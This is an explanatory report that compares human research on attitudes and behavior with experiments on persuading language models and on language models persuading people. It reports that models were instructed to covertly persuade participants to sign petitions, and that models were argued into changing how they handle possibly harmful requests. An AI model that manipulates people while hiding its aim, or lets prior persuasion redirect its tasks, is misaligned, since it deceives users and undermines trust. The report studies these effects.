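# Does persuasion carry over into later behavior? Human research as a model for testing language models

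## The question and the chain of claims behind it

Persuasion research is the part of social psychology that studies how messages change people's opinions. One of its oldest questions is whether a change of opinion carries over into later behavior. Researchers now ask the same question about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people increasingly give these models tasks (searching the web, writing code) in the same session in which someone may have argued with them.

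Suppose a woman spends half an hour discussing online privacy with a colleague. At first she wants the government to regulate what companies collect, but the colleague persuades her that people should look after their own privacy and the state should mostly keep out of it. That evening her uncle, who has just learned that he has type 2 diabetes, asks her to look up treatments. Does the earlier conversation change how she searches? *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of topics to illustrate what might happen to an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools.

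The conversation could affect her search in at least two ways, even though privacy law has no bearing on insulin. Her new opinion may belong to a broader outlook that individuals should look after themselves, and that outlook might draw her towards diet and exercise and away from government health pages. Or the conversation may have changed how she works without changing her wider outlook. Having just given way to one confident argument, she might accept the first confident web page too. The opinion affects the search only in the first case, so a difference in her search would not by itself show that the new opinion caused it.

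### Terms

An attitude is an evaluation, for or against, of a person, group, policy, object or act. The textbook chapter *Exploring Attitudes* gives "I love Cheerios" and "I hate snakes" as examples, and its definition requires the evaluation to be relatively enduring. This report leaves out that requirement because whether a newly changed opinion lasts is one of the questions in dispute and should be tested.

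An induced attitude is one that an experimenter has created or shifted, rather than one the subject already held. The term also fits a change in attitude that the colleague caused, though he was not running an experiment. A stated stance is what a person or model says its position is when asked. Researchers can't observe attitudes directly, so they mostly infer them from stated stances. These inferences can be wrong, since the woman, for example, might have agreed only because she wanted to get back to work.

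Behavior means what the subject does other than report a position, such as signing, buying, voting, or choosing which pages to read. Saying and doing are harder to separate in a language model, because its search queries and its stated opinions are both text. A search query counts as behavior because it is part of carrying out a task.

Behaviors differ in how close they lie to the subject of the persuasion, and much of the disagreement over carry-over turns on which kind a study measured. In the privacy case:

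- Matched behavior is the act that the attitude is about. A campaigner asks the woman to sign a petition for a privacy law, and she declines.
- Neighboring behavior touches the subject without being that act. A friend asks her which messaging app to install, and privacy is one consideration among several.
- Unrelated behavior is a later act whose topic and instructions do not mention the subject of the persuasion. The diabetes search is the example.

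A later task is "unrelated" here if its topic and instructions differ from those of the persuasion, but the same principle may still bear on both. For example, a report on diabetes could easily cover sugar taxes, and someone newly suspicious of regulation might write that part differently.

### How the doubt arose

According to Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, most early attitude researchers assumed that attitudes guide behavior, and early measurements seemed to fit that assumption. For example, divinity students held more favorable attitudes towards the church than other students did.

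The sociologist Richard LaPiere thought the assumption was unproven. Between 1930 and 1932 he travelled through the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of strong and open prejudice against Chinese people. *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of university lecture slides on the study, gives the counts. The party visited 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes and 184 restaurants and cafes, and only one of the 251 turned them away. Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to the establishment to ask whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. He also received 128 replies from places the party had never visited, and the results were similar (113 no, 14 unsure, one yes), so it is unlikely that the visits themselves had made the establishments less willing to accept Chinese guests.

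LaPiere published the result in 1934, and it became the standard illustration of people saying one thing and doing another. But the comparison has a serious flaw, which Ajzen and colleagues credit Dillehay (1973) with pointing out. The person who carried the bags or served the meal was probably a clerk or a waiter, while the person who answered the letter may well have been the owner or manager. If the two measurements came from different people, the gap between them cannot show that anyone acted against their own attitude.

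The letter and the visit differed in other ways too. The letter asked about a whole group of people, whereas the clerk faced two well-dressed, charming guests who spoke unaccented English and usually had a white American with them. The couple also got service 31 times when LaPiere was absent, so his presence cannot be the whole explanation. Later researchers would call this mismatch between the question and the act a failure of compatibility. About half the establishments never replied to the letter, so their views are unknown.

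Researchers also disagree about what LaPiere meant to show. He used "attitude" for a tendency to act in a certain way. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that, by that definition, he had found a gap between true attitudes and questionnaire answers, which readers have commonly mistaken for a gap between attitudes and behavior. In this report's terms, the letters collected stated stances, and arguably not even those, since saying whom you will admit is closer to predicting your own behavior than to evaluating anyone. All these objections weaken LaPiere's doubt about questionnaires less than they weaken the stronger conclusion that attitudes do not matter.

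Later studies did measure the same people twice. Ajzen and colleagues describe one by Corey (1937), who recorded college students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester and then gave them repeated chances to cheat by letting them score their own tests. He found virtually no correlation between the students' attitudes and their cheating. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise together exactly). Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so an r of .30 corresponds to 9 percent.

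In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the scattered studies. In *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, Frymier and Nadler (2017) count 42 studies in his review, on subjects that included jobs, breastfeeding and ethnic groups. Some of the correlations between attitudes and behavior reached .60, but Wicker wrote that they were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero", and the lecture slides put the average at about .15. Wicker also doubted that people have stable underlying attitudes that guide both what they say and what they do.

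Wicker's critics replied that he had relied on laboratory experiments and overlooked surveys. Attitudes to political candidates, for instance, predict votes well. Frymier and Nadler report that a broader review by Schuman and Johnson (1976), which included survey research, found that the relation between attitudes and behavior was typically small to moderate. Most social psychologists nonetheless accepted that the field had a problem, and the question shifted from whether attitudes predict behavior to when they do.

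LaPiere's letters and the correlations in Wicker's review do not settle whether persuasion carries over into later behavior, because they concern attitudes that people already held. Ajzen and colleagues note that postwar persuasion researchers mostly assumed that a changed attitude would change behavior. Wicker's review did not test that assumption, but it gave reason to doubt it. If long-held attitudes often predict behavior poorly, there is no obvious reason to expect an attitude formed an hour ago to predict it better.

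### Five claims

To get from "the message persuaded the subject" to "the subject will act differently elsewhere", one has to believe several things at once. In the order in which the woman's day would test them:

1. The message changes the stated stance. When someone asks her again, she says that people should look after their own privacy.
2. The new stance governs matched behavior. She refuses to sign the petition that she would have signed that morning.
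3. The change lasts. She would still refuse next month.
4. The change reaches unrelated behavior. Her search for diabetes treatments goes differently.
5. All this happens outside the test, in ordinary life, where no experimenter has arranged the conversation or is waiting to record what follows.

Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. Experiments on language models have already tested the first two separately. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tried several persuasion techniques and measured stated beliefs separately from behavior. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the rate of shifts in stated belief reached 72.7 percent when the persuader supplied relevant facts. In a comparison of GPT-5 with another commercial model, the choice of technique significantly affected the models' stated beliefs but had no detectable effect on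 their behavior. Behavior may still have changed, but ranking the techniques by their effect on stated beliefs would have revealed little about their effect on behavior.

The chain also weakens with each step, and a rough calculation shows how fast. Researchers who compare a persuaded group with an unpersuaded one usually report an effect size, d, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary around their average). If the persuaded group averages 5.5 on an agreement scale, the other group averages 5.0 and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5.

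Suppose a message shifts an attitude by 0.5 standard deviations, and the attitude correlates at .30 with a matched act, which Wicker thought was near the top of the usual range. Even on the generous assumption that the correlation arises entirely because the attitude causes the act, the message shifts the act by only about 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.15 standard deviations. An experiment with the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting an effect needs a little over 60 people per group to find a d of 0.5, and about 700 per group to find a d of 0.15. The second figure is for matched behavior measured immediately, and it rises if the effect weakens over time or between topics as different as privacy and diabetes. A small study that finds no change in unrelated behavior is therefore weak evidence that there was none, and a small study that finds a large change may have found an effect of something other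 than the attitude.

That last possibility is why the claims form a chain rather than a list. Psychologists use the word "mediation" for the claim that a treatment changes behavior by changing an attitude. A message can also change behavior in other ways, such as by tiring people or putting them in a compliant mood. The fourth claim would then look true in the data even though the first was false.

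### A language model as the subject

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which words are likely to come next. It adds one, then repeats the process on the longer text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that its developers fix during training. In ordinary use, the parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next while the text changes.

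A model's context window is the text it can read while it produces its next answer, including the earlier conversation. Suppose a user argues a model into the hands-off position on privacy and then asks for a summary of diabetes treatments. The user's arguments and the model's stated agreement are still in the window, and the model computes its searches from all of it. The program itself has not changed, so if the user deletes the privacy conversation, every trace of the persuasion is gone. This is not true of human subjects. The context window therefore adds a third route to the two in the woman's case, because earlier text can alter later output just by being there, whatever stance it argued for.

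The other way to change a model is fine-tuning, which is further training that alters the model's parameters, so the change outlasts any one conversation. An experimenter could train a model on many dialogues that defend the hands-off position, then start a new conversation in which nobody has mentioned privacy. This is closer to the case of a person whose mind stays changed after a discussion ends. But the comparison is loose because the model uses the same parameters for every task, so fine-tuning meant to change one opinion may change other things too.

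A model has no memory between conversations unless somebody supplies one. Some products save notes and place them in the context window of the next conversation, and a researcher can paste in an old transcript. The third claim, that the change lasts, therefore has two parts for a model. A stance may last through twenty more exchanges in one conversation, and it may or may not appear in a new one.

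Jeong and colleagues keep the conversation in place within each trial, so that the persuasion can affect the task, and start the agent afresh between trials. The same model can therefore go through a persuasive conversation and then a neutral one without remembering the first. Psychologists cannot do this with a person, so they have to compare different people or accept that the first session affects the second. Results still vary by chance, because a model usually picks its next word partly at random and identical instructions produce different runs. In the tasks that Jeong and colleagues set, the standard deviation of a measure often exceeded its average. Researchers therefore still need to do many runs and compare averages.

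Dillehay's objection to LaPiere, that the manager who answered the letter may not have been the clerk at the desk, applies here in a different form. Suppose a researcher persuades a model and records its stance in one conversation, then sets the diabetes task in a new one and carries nothing over. The parameters are the same in both, but the second conversation lacks the arguments and therefore any effect they had. Running both steps in a single conversation solves this problem but creates another, because the question about the model's stance and its answer are then part of the text it works from on the diabetes task.

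## When attitudes predict behavior, and when changing them changes it

### How well attitudes predict behavior on average

Later reviewers had many more studies than the few dozen available to Wicker, and they found a somewhat stronger link between attitudes and behavior. Kraus (1995) pooled 88 studies and found an average correlation of .38. Wallace, Paulson, Lord and Bond (2005) pooled 797 and found .41. Correlations of that size account for roughly 14 to 17 percent of the variation in behavior, so a researcher who knows someone's attitude still can't say much about what that person will do on a particular occasion.

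The averages cover very different studies. In an analysis of 466 effect sizes, Wallace and colleagues found lower correlations for behaviors that are difficult to carry out and for behaviors that people are under social pressure to perform. Ajzen and colleagues give having an abortion as an example of a difficult behavior and finishing high school as an example of a pressured one. They suspect that difficulty lowers the correlation because someone who approves of abortion still needs a clinic within reach, money and time off work to have one. Social pressure probably lowers it by reducing variation in behavior. If nearly everyone feels obliged to finish school, students who hate school finish it too, which leaves little variation for attitudes to explain.

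Some attitudes also predict behavior better than others, such as those that people hold with certainty or can recall quickly. But one of the best-documented reasons for a low correlation between attitudes and behavior is the researcher's choice of what to ask and what to record.

### Compatibility

Ajzen and Fishbein argued in 1977 that any single behavior has four elements: an action, a target, a context and a time. In an adult education example from Ajzen and colleagues, the action is enrolling, the target is a course, the context is the local college that teaches it, and the time is when the course is next offered. Under the principle of compatibility, the attitude question should specify the same four elements as the behavior. A question about the value of adult education includes only a vague version of the target, so it should predict enrollment badly.

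A question can be general, as long as the record of behavior is equally general on each element. For example, a researcher who only wants to know whether people take a course somewhere in the next year should leave the college out of the question, because the record leaves it out too.

In the standard demonstration, Davidson and Jaccard (1979) asked women about their attitudes to contraception in four ways, each more specific than the last. Two years later they found out whether the women had used birth control pills in the meantime.

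| Attitude toward | Elements shared with the behavior | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control | Target, very loosely | .08 |
| Birth control pills | Target | .32 |
| Using birth control pills | Target, action | .53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | Target, action, time | .57 |

The women and the behavior are the same in every row; only the question changes. A researcher who had asked only about birth control would have concluded that attitudes have almost nothing to do with taking the pill. But a woman can approve of birth control and not take the pill because she uses another method, wants a baby, or has a medical reason to avoid it. When the question is about using pills herself, her answer already takes those reasons into account. That may be why naming the action raised the correlation so much, from .32 to .53, while naming the period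 added only .04.

Other comparisons gave similar results. Kraus found eight studies that varied only compatibility. In these, attitudes toward the behavior correlated with it at .54 on average, and general attitudes toward the object at .13. Ajzen and colleagues compared two older studies. Ostrom (1969) used attitudes toward the church to predict particular acts such as giving money, and the median correlation was .19. Kothandapani (1971) used attitudes toward using birth control to predict contraceptive use, and the median was .68. The answer format can also matter. When Courneya and McAuley (1994) asked people how many times they intended to exercise in the next four weeks, the answers correlated at .60 with the number of times they did. Answers on a scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely" correlated at .44.

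Compatibility may improve prediction partly because it makes the attitude question nearly identical to the behavior. "Do you favor using the pill over the next two years?" is close to "Will you use the pill?" Many of these studies also measure behavior with a later questionnaire, so a wish to look consistent could raise the correlation. That wish can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because women in the pill study could have had it when answering the vaguer questions too.

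A limitation of this reply is that the attitudes that predict a behavior well are narrow, and they predict little beyond that behavior. In the privacy example, the woman's attitude toward signing a particular petition that afternoon would probably predict whether she signs, but that attitude shares no action, target or context with a search for diabetes treatments. Her broader outlook on self-reliance might be relevant to the search, but broad attitudes correlate with single acts at about .13.

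### One act or many

General attitudes predict behavior much better when researchers record many acts. Weigel and Newman (1976) measured how much residents of a New England town cared about environmental quality. Over the following months, they gave the same people 14 opportunities to act on that concern, including signing and circulating petitions, joining a litter pick-up and putting out recycling on eight separate occasions. The attitude measure correlated with single acts at .29 on average. The average rose to .42 when they combined repeated observations of the same kind of act, and the correlation with an index of all 14 was .62.

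Ajzen and colleagues report the same pattern elsewhere. Sivacek and Crano (1982) asked students about their attitudes toward a proposed graduation exam, then recorded whether they signed a petition against it, whether they volunteered to help the campaign, and how many hours they pledged. Attitudes correlated with the three individual actions at .34 to .43, and with a scale combining all three at .60. Fishbein and Ajzen (1974) had people report on 100 religious behaviors. Attitudes toward religion mostly predicted individual behaviors poorly, but correlated with the total at .61 to .71.

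The gain is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an attitude correlates at r with each of k acts, and the acts correlate with one another at q on average. The attitude then correlates with their sum at

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)q)).

With r = .29 and k = 14, Weigel and Newman's .62 corresponds to a q of about .16, meaning that people who did one environmentally friendly thing were only slightly more likely to do any other. Each act has its own causes, such as rain on the day of the litter pick-up or a rude petitioner. These tend to cancel out in a total, while the shared influence of the attitude adds up.

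Repeatedly measuring the same act is not enough, however. Recording someone's recycling for fourteen weeks would measure recycling very reliably, but a person who cares about the environment may express it by signing petitions. Ajzen and colleagues therefore insist that the set of acts should represent the whole domain. This is a problem for carry-over experiments, many of which follow the persuasion with a single task. If a changed outlook affects unrelated behavior at all, it probably changes each act only a little, so a single task is poorly suited to detecting the effect.

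### Does changing the attitude change the act?

The evidence so far concerns prediction, and a correlation can be useful for prediction without showing what causes what. People who favor recycling may recycle because they favor it. They may also have started because the city handed out bins and come to favor it afterwards, or they may live among neighbors who encouraged both the opinion and the habit. All three explanations produce the same correlation, but a leaflet that persuaded people to favor recycling would be likely to increase recycling only under the first.

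To test whether a supposed cause of behavior, such as an attitude, affects it, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment that changes the supposed cause or to a control group, and then compare the groups' later behavior. Much of this work follows the reasoned action approach, a family of theories that Ajzen and Fishbein developed. These theories hold that intentions lead to behavior, and that a person's intention depends on three things: their attitude toward the behavior, the perceived norm (whether they think people important to them would approve) and self-efficacy (whether they feel able to do it).

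Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, tested the last step, from intention to behavior. They collected 47 experiments in which a treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions compared with a control group. The average change was d = 0.66 in intention and d = 0.36 in behavior, a little over half as large. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 percent of the control group, but was ahead of only about 64 percent in behavior. Stronger intentions changed behavior less when people had little control over the behavior and when it was the kind that becomes a habit.

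Sheeran, Maki and colleagues (2016) then examined the earlier step, in *The Impact of Changing Attitudes, Norms, and Self-Efficacy on Health-Related Intentions and Behavior*. They found 204 experimental tests in which a treatment had changed attitudes, norms or self-efficacy. Where treatments changed attitudes, intentions moved by 0.48 standard deviations and behavior by 0.38. The figures were 0.49 and 0.36 for norms, and 0.51 and 0.47 for self-efficacy. This is reasonably direct support for the claim that a new attitude governs matched behavior. The 0.38 change in behavior is also much larger than the 0.15 expected from a half-standard-deviation shift in attitude if the correlation were Wicker's .30.

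There are several possible reasons for the difference. The health experiments mostly measured attitudes toward the same behavior they recorded, so compatibility was probably high. Small experiments that find no effect are also less likely to be published, which inflates the average effect. And a program that persuades people that exercise is good for them usually also helps them in other ways, such as showing them how to start, setting a date, or bringing them together with people who exercise, so the change in attitude may not have caused all of the change in behavior.

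### What a claim of mediation requires

Suppose a researcher shows a random half of a crowd a message in favor of a petition, asks everyone how much they support it, and then invites them to sign. The people who saw the message report more support and sign more often. It is tempting to conclude that the message raised signing by raising support. That conclusion depends on several premises:

1. The message raised support. Random assignment settles this, apart from sampling error.
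2. Raising support by itself would make people more likely to sign. Random assignment doesn't settle this, because the researcher assigned messages to people and did not assign levels of support.
3. Support changed before the decision to sign. Someone who decided to sign halfway through the message might have reported more support to match.
4. The analysis keeps the effect of support apart from everything else the message did, such as making people feel guilty or telling them that signing takes ten seconds.
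5. The people whose support rose are also people whose signing depends on their support.

Researchers usually defend the second premise with a regression, a method that estimates how one quantity varies with another while holding others fixed. In its simplest form there are two equations:

support = a × message + u

signing = c × message + b × support + v

Here u and v stand for everything else that affects support and signing. The researcher multiplies a by b to get the mediated effect, while c is the effect by all other routes. This works only if u and v are unrelated, and they often aren't. For example, someone in an obliging mood will rate the petition more highly and sign more readily, regardless of the message. If v rises by s for each unit of u, the regression estimates b + s instead of b. With a = 0.5, a true b of zero and s = 0.3, the estimated mediated effect is 0.15, even though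 the attitude has no effect on signing. A larger sample doesn't reduce this error.

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) criticize this practice in *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?* They think it would be better to manipulate the attitude experimentally too. But researchers can't set an attitude directly, so they need another message to change it, and that message may also change people's moods or their knowledge of how to sign.

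Bullock, Green and Ha also object that people differ, so two perfect experiments, one measuring how a message changes support and the other how support changes behavior, could still mislead. Suppose a message raises support for a petition by one point in half of an audience, but these people never sign petitions. The other half already support the petition as much as they ever will, so the message doesn't change their support, though each extra point would have made them 20 percentage points more likely to sign. On average, the message raises support by half a point, and each point of support raises signing by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these averages gives a mediated effect of 5 percentage points, but the true mediated effect is zero for everyone. Bullock, Green and Ha conclude that establishing mediation takes a program of experiments designed for the purpose.

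Whether people sign because their attitude has changed or because they are in an obliging mood matters a great deal for carry-over, though it matters little to a campaigner who just wants signatures. A new attitude should push later behavior toward the position the message argued for, while an obliging mood should make people more likely to agree to later requests, whatever the message argued for.

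### Petitions: support and signatures move separately

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both attitudes and behavior in the same people, with AI models as the persuaders. The researchers recruited 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, who gave 17,950 responses in all. In each study, participants drew one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of mother pigs. They rated their support for the petition and its sponsoring organization on 7-point scales, then chatted with a language model for about seven minutes. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

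Afterwards everyone restated their support and got the chance to sign. To sign, they had to enter their first name, last name and email address in a real petition form, agree to receive updates from the organization, and press the button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

In the first study (8,000 people, September 2025), the persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points over the control group. In the second (9,950 people, March 2026), which used newer models and different instructions, it raised signing by 19.7 points. The conversation also increased donations, though less strongly. Participants in the first study gave the organization about £0.08 more of their bonus payment and were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could switch it to another charity. They also clicked slightly more in a tedious task that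 earned money for the cause, but that effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether the versions of the conversation that raised support for the petition most also raised signing most. The first study had 15 versions (five models, each with three kinds of instruction), and the second had eight persuasion strategies. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was .05 across the 15 versions and .18 across the eight strategies, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

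The contrast between attitudes and behavior is clearest for factual arguments. In the first study, instructions to argue from facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of randomly generated instructions, but the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second study, the factual strategy was among the best at raising support and the worst at raising signing. Versions that participants rated as teaching them more also moved attitudes more (r = .87 and .85 in the two studies), but the correlation between these ratings and signing was slightly negative.

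The factual strategy still raised signing by 16.2 points over the control group. This is a large effect, though the smallest of any strategy. A combined strategy that let the model choose among all the techniques had the largest effect, at 23.7 points, and the others fell in between.

The near-zero correlations also deserve some caution, because each data point is a condition, not a person. With eight data points, a correlation has to exceed about .71 to be statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −.60 to .79 for the correlation of .18, and from about −.47 to .55 for the correlation of .05, which is based on 15 data points. The signing effects also spanned only 7.5 percentage points, and with about 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone would scatter the measured signing rates by around 1.5 points. The strategies did differ by more than chance, but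 a modest real correlation with attitude change could easily go unnoticed. The data give no evidence of a link, but they don't show that the two kinds of change "are uncorrelated", as the paper's heading claims.

A different comparison is better evidence against mediation. In the second study, the conversations moved support for the petition by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 percentage points, so if signing rises linearly with support, a shift of 0.15 could add at most 7.5 points to the signing rate, even with a perfect correlation. The conversations added 19.7 points. Unless signing jumps sharply at some threshold of support, most of the increase must have come from something other than the measured change in support.

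Hackenburg and colleagues explain the result with a distinction from political science between persuasion, which changes the minds of people who disagree, and mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act. In exploratory analyses, the attitude effects were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and the signing effects among people who had. The researchers checked and concluded that this was not merely because supporters were already near the top of the scale. The pattern resembles the split crowd in the example above, where the averages suggest that changed attitudes led people to act, though this was true of few individuals.

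Compatibility is another possible explanation, and it could be true alongside theirs. The scales measured support for the petition and the organization, while the behavior was immediately giving a name and email address to a campaign that would send messages. Someone can fully endorse proportional representation and still not want to be on a mailing list. A question about signing this petition now, with one's own email address, might have tracked the signatures better. The experiments therefore don't show whether part of the effect came through attitudes toward signing, but they are strong evidence that it didn't come through a general shift in support.

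This is mixed evidence on whether persuasion carries over into later behavior. A conversation can change matched behavior a lot while changing the stated stance very little. But the behavior was the exact act the models had asked for about a minute earlier.

### What language models state and what they choose

For language models, Wicker's question becomes whether a model's stated values predict its choices when nobody has tried to change either. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tests this with 56 values from a standard psychological list, such as loyalty, creativity and social power. It pairs each value with every combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria or religion in the United States, for a total of 7,392 cases. In one task, the model states how far it agrees with the value in that setting. In a separate task, it chooses between two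 descriptions of an action, one that expresses the value and one that rejects it.

GPT-4o contradicted itself least often, in 14.25 percent of cases, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo most often, in 19.22 percent. In one case about working life in India, a model rejected social power as a value and then chose the option to make decisions for the team and enforce its own deadlines.

Whether 14 to 19 percent is a lot depends on the measure. Shen and colleagues emphasize a stricter score, F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well the two tasks agree on when a model disagrees with a value. GPT-4o-mini scored best at about .56, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored .18. The models agreed with most values, and the researchers estimate that random guessing would score around .3. Raw agreement of 85 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because a model that gives the favorable answer three times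 in four on both tasks will give matching answers about 62 percent of the time even if the two are unrelated. So the stated values predict the choices better than chance for most of the models, but far from perfectly.

The compatibility principle would lead us to expect this. "Social power" is a very general attitude, while "I make decisions for my family about which health care provider to visit" is a single, specific act. Another mismatch on the list pairs valuing loyalty to a religious group with criticizing its members in public, and a person can do both. The test resembles the studies that disappointed Wicker, except that its "action" is a choice between two sentences. It shows that a model's general statements are an unreliable guide to its particular choices, but not that its view of a particular act would be an unreliable guide to whether it chooses that act.

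*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measured models' stated beliefs and behavior before and after several activities. In the persuasion and debate conditions, two models argued for ten rounds about a moral dilemma or about whether to answer a possibly harmful request. In two other conditions, the model read long political texts or researched them on the web, with nobody trying to convince it. The table shows how often GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, changed their answers.

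| Activity | GPT-5, stated | GPT-5, behavior | Claude Sonnet 4, stated | Claude Sonnet 4, behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Web research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

All of the behavior tested here is on the same subject as the persuasion, so the results apply to matched behavior, not unrelated tasks. Some of it is also very close to a stated stance. In one dilemma, street artists want to perform without a permit for amplified sound. The stance question is whether the city should allow it, and the behavior question is what the model would decide as a city official. Other tests come closer to action by giving the model simulated tools. In one, the model processes entry applications at a border and must approve or deny an applicant who has no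 documents. A second model, GPT-5-mini, classifies a denial as support for stricter immigration controls, although a clerk who was just following the rules would also deny the application.

Geng and colleagues describe their results in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write in the abstract that the changes in behavior "align with stated belief shifts", but they head their main results "Stated belief and behavior are misaligned", then call the misalignment partial in the paragraph below. Their table fits the heading better. When another model argued with them, GPT-5 changed its statements more than its behavior, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behavior more than its statements.

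After debate, GPT-5 changed its stated answer in 54.7 percent of cases and its behavior in 40.6 percent. These percentages don't establish even the agreement in the abstract. They add up to less than 100, so in principle the model could have changed its statement in one set of dilemmas and its behavior in an entirely separate set. Showing that behavior follows belief would require reporting how often the behavior changed in the cases where the statement had changed, and how often it changed in the rest.

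The finding that the choice of persuasion technique affected stated beliefs but not behavior is similarly ambiguous. GPT-5 changed its behavior in 40.0 to 43.9 percent of cases across techniques, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 36.7 to 43.9 percent. This looks like the petition experiments, where the choice of strategy mattered for support and much less for signatures. But a noisy measure that changed by itself about 40 percent of the time would also produce similar rates for every technique.

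The study describes no control condition in which the researchers ask the same question twice with nothing persuasive in between. Some answers would change anyway, because models pick words partly at random. If a model chooses an option with probability p each time, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That comes to 18 percent for a model that gives its preferred answer nine times in ten, and 40 percent for one that does so about 72 percent of the time. The probability can't exceed 50 percent, so random variation alone can't explain why GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent of its stated answers, but it could in principle account for any of the behavior figures in the table. The researchers made the problem worse by choosing dilemmas and requests on which the two models disagreed, because some of those disagreements will have been due to chance and would disappear if the models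 were asked again.

The web research condition gives a rough idea of how large the problem is. After researching a political text, GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of the positions it stated in the survey, but its behavior changed in 9.9 percent of cases. It is plausible that about a tenth of the behavioral results flip whatever happens between the two tests. The moral dilemmas used a different behavior test, though, so that rate may not apply to them.

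For the reading condition, Geng and colleagues tested whether the average share of changed answers was greater than zero. Passing this test means little, because a share can't be negative and any random variation will push the average above zero. The direction of the changes is better evidence. The models' stated positions moved towards conservatism after they read conservative texts and towards progressivism after they read progressive ones, which random variation would not produce. Random variation also can't easily explain the results of the arguments between models. GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4's behavior changed substantially more often after ten rounds than after two, while their stated beliefs had mostly changed early on. So persuasion probably did affect behavior, but the size of the effect is less clear. The 43.3 percent for GPT-5 includes any changes that would have happened anyway,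 whereas the 19.7 points in the petition experiment are what remained after Hackenburg and colleagues subtracted the control group.

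## What makes an attitude strong

Social psychologists define the strength of an attitude as how long it lasts, how well it resists attack, and how much it influences thought and behavior. Krosnick and Petty proposed a definition along these lines in 1995, and it has become widely accepted. Two people can give the same answer on a 7-point scale after the same conversation about privacy, yet hold attitudes of different strength. A week later, one might sign a petition that opposes their view because the campaigner seems nice, while the other refuses, argues with a friend about it, and still holds the view a year later.

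The definition lists four consequences and leaves open what produces them. Researchers have therefore looked for attributes that distinguish strong attitudes from weak ones. The main ones are:

- importance, or how much the person cares about the attitude
- certainty, or how sure the person is that it is right
- knowledge, or how much the person knows about its subject
- accessibility, or how quickly it comes to mind
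- ambivalence, or how far favorable and unfavorable reactions mix
- extremity, or how far it lies from neutral

High scores on these attributes are usually associated with stronger attitudes, except for ambivalence, which is associated with weaker ones. The amount of thought behind an attitude also matters. A person can score high on one attribute and low on another. For example, after half an hour with her colleague, the woman may be quite certain of her new view but know very little about privacy law.

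### What people report and what they show

In 1996 the psychologist John Bassili divided the attributes by how researchers measure them. People report some of them directly, for example by answering "How sure are you of this opinion?" Researchers measure others through performance, for example by timing how fast someone gives an opinion or counting the good and bad things a person lists about a policy. Bassili expected performance to be the better guide to strength because people seldom store impressions of their own attitudes in memory. Someone who has never wondered how certain she is about privacy presumably works out an answer when asked.

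Bassili's division suits measurements better than attributes, because researchers can measure many attributes both ways. For example, they can ask people how much they know about a policy, or have them write down what they know. The two results sometimes agree poorly, perhaps only because people judge their own knowledge inaccurately.

Barden and Petty (2008) found evidence that the strength of an attitude depends partly on how much people believe they have thought about it, apart from how much they actually have. College students read strong arguments for a new university internet policy and then took a quiz, which the researchers had made either easy or very difficult. The researchers told them that their score reflected how much they had thought about the arguments. Students with the easy quiz believed they had thought more, felt more certain of their opinions, and were more willing to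 act on them. The quiz came after the reading, so it could not have changed how much thinking they had done. Their greater willingness may not have led to action, since Webb and Sheeran's review found that behavior changes less than intentions do.

### New attitudes and later acts

Most evidence on attitude strength comes from attitudes people already held, so past behavior may explain both an attitude's strength and later behavior. For example, a loyal voter's opinion of a party may come to mind quickly because she has voted for it for twenty years, which may also explain why she votes for it again.

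The meta-analysis *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) reduced this problem by pooling only studies in which people formed an attitude toward something unfamiliar. The objects included new puzzles, candy bars that the researchers described as successful abroad, and a plan for comprehensive exams at the students' own university. People learned about the object or tried it, rated it, and then had a chance to act, for example by playing with the puzzles in a free period or voting on the exams in a laboratory poll. Across 128 conditions and 4,598 people, the average correlation between the new attitude and the later act was .52, and individual conditions ranged from −.24 to .81.

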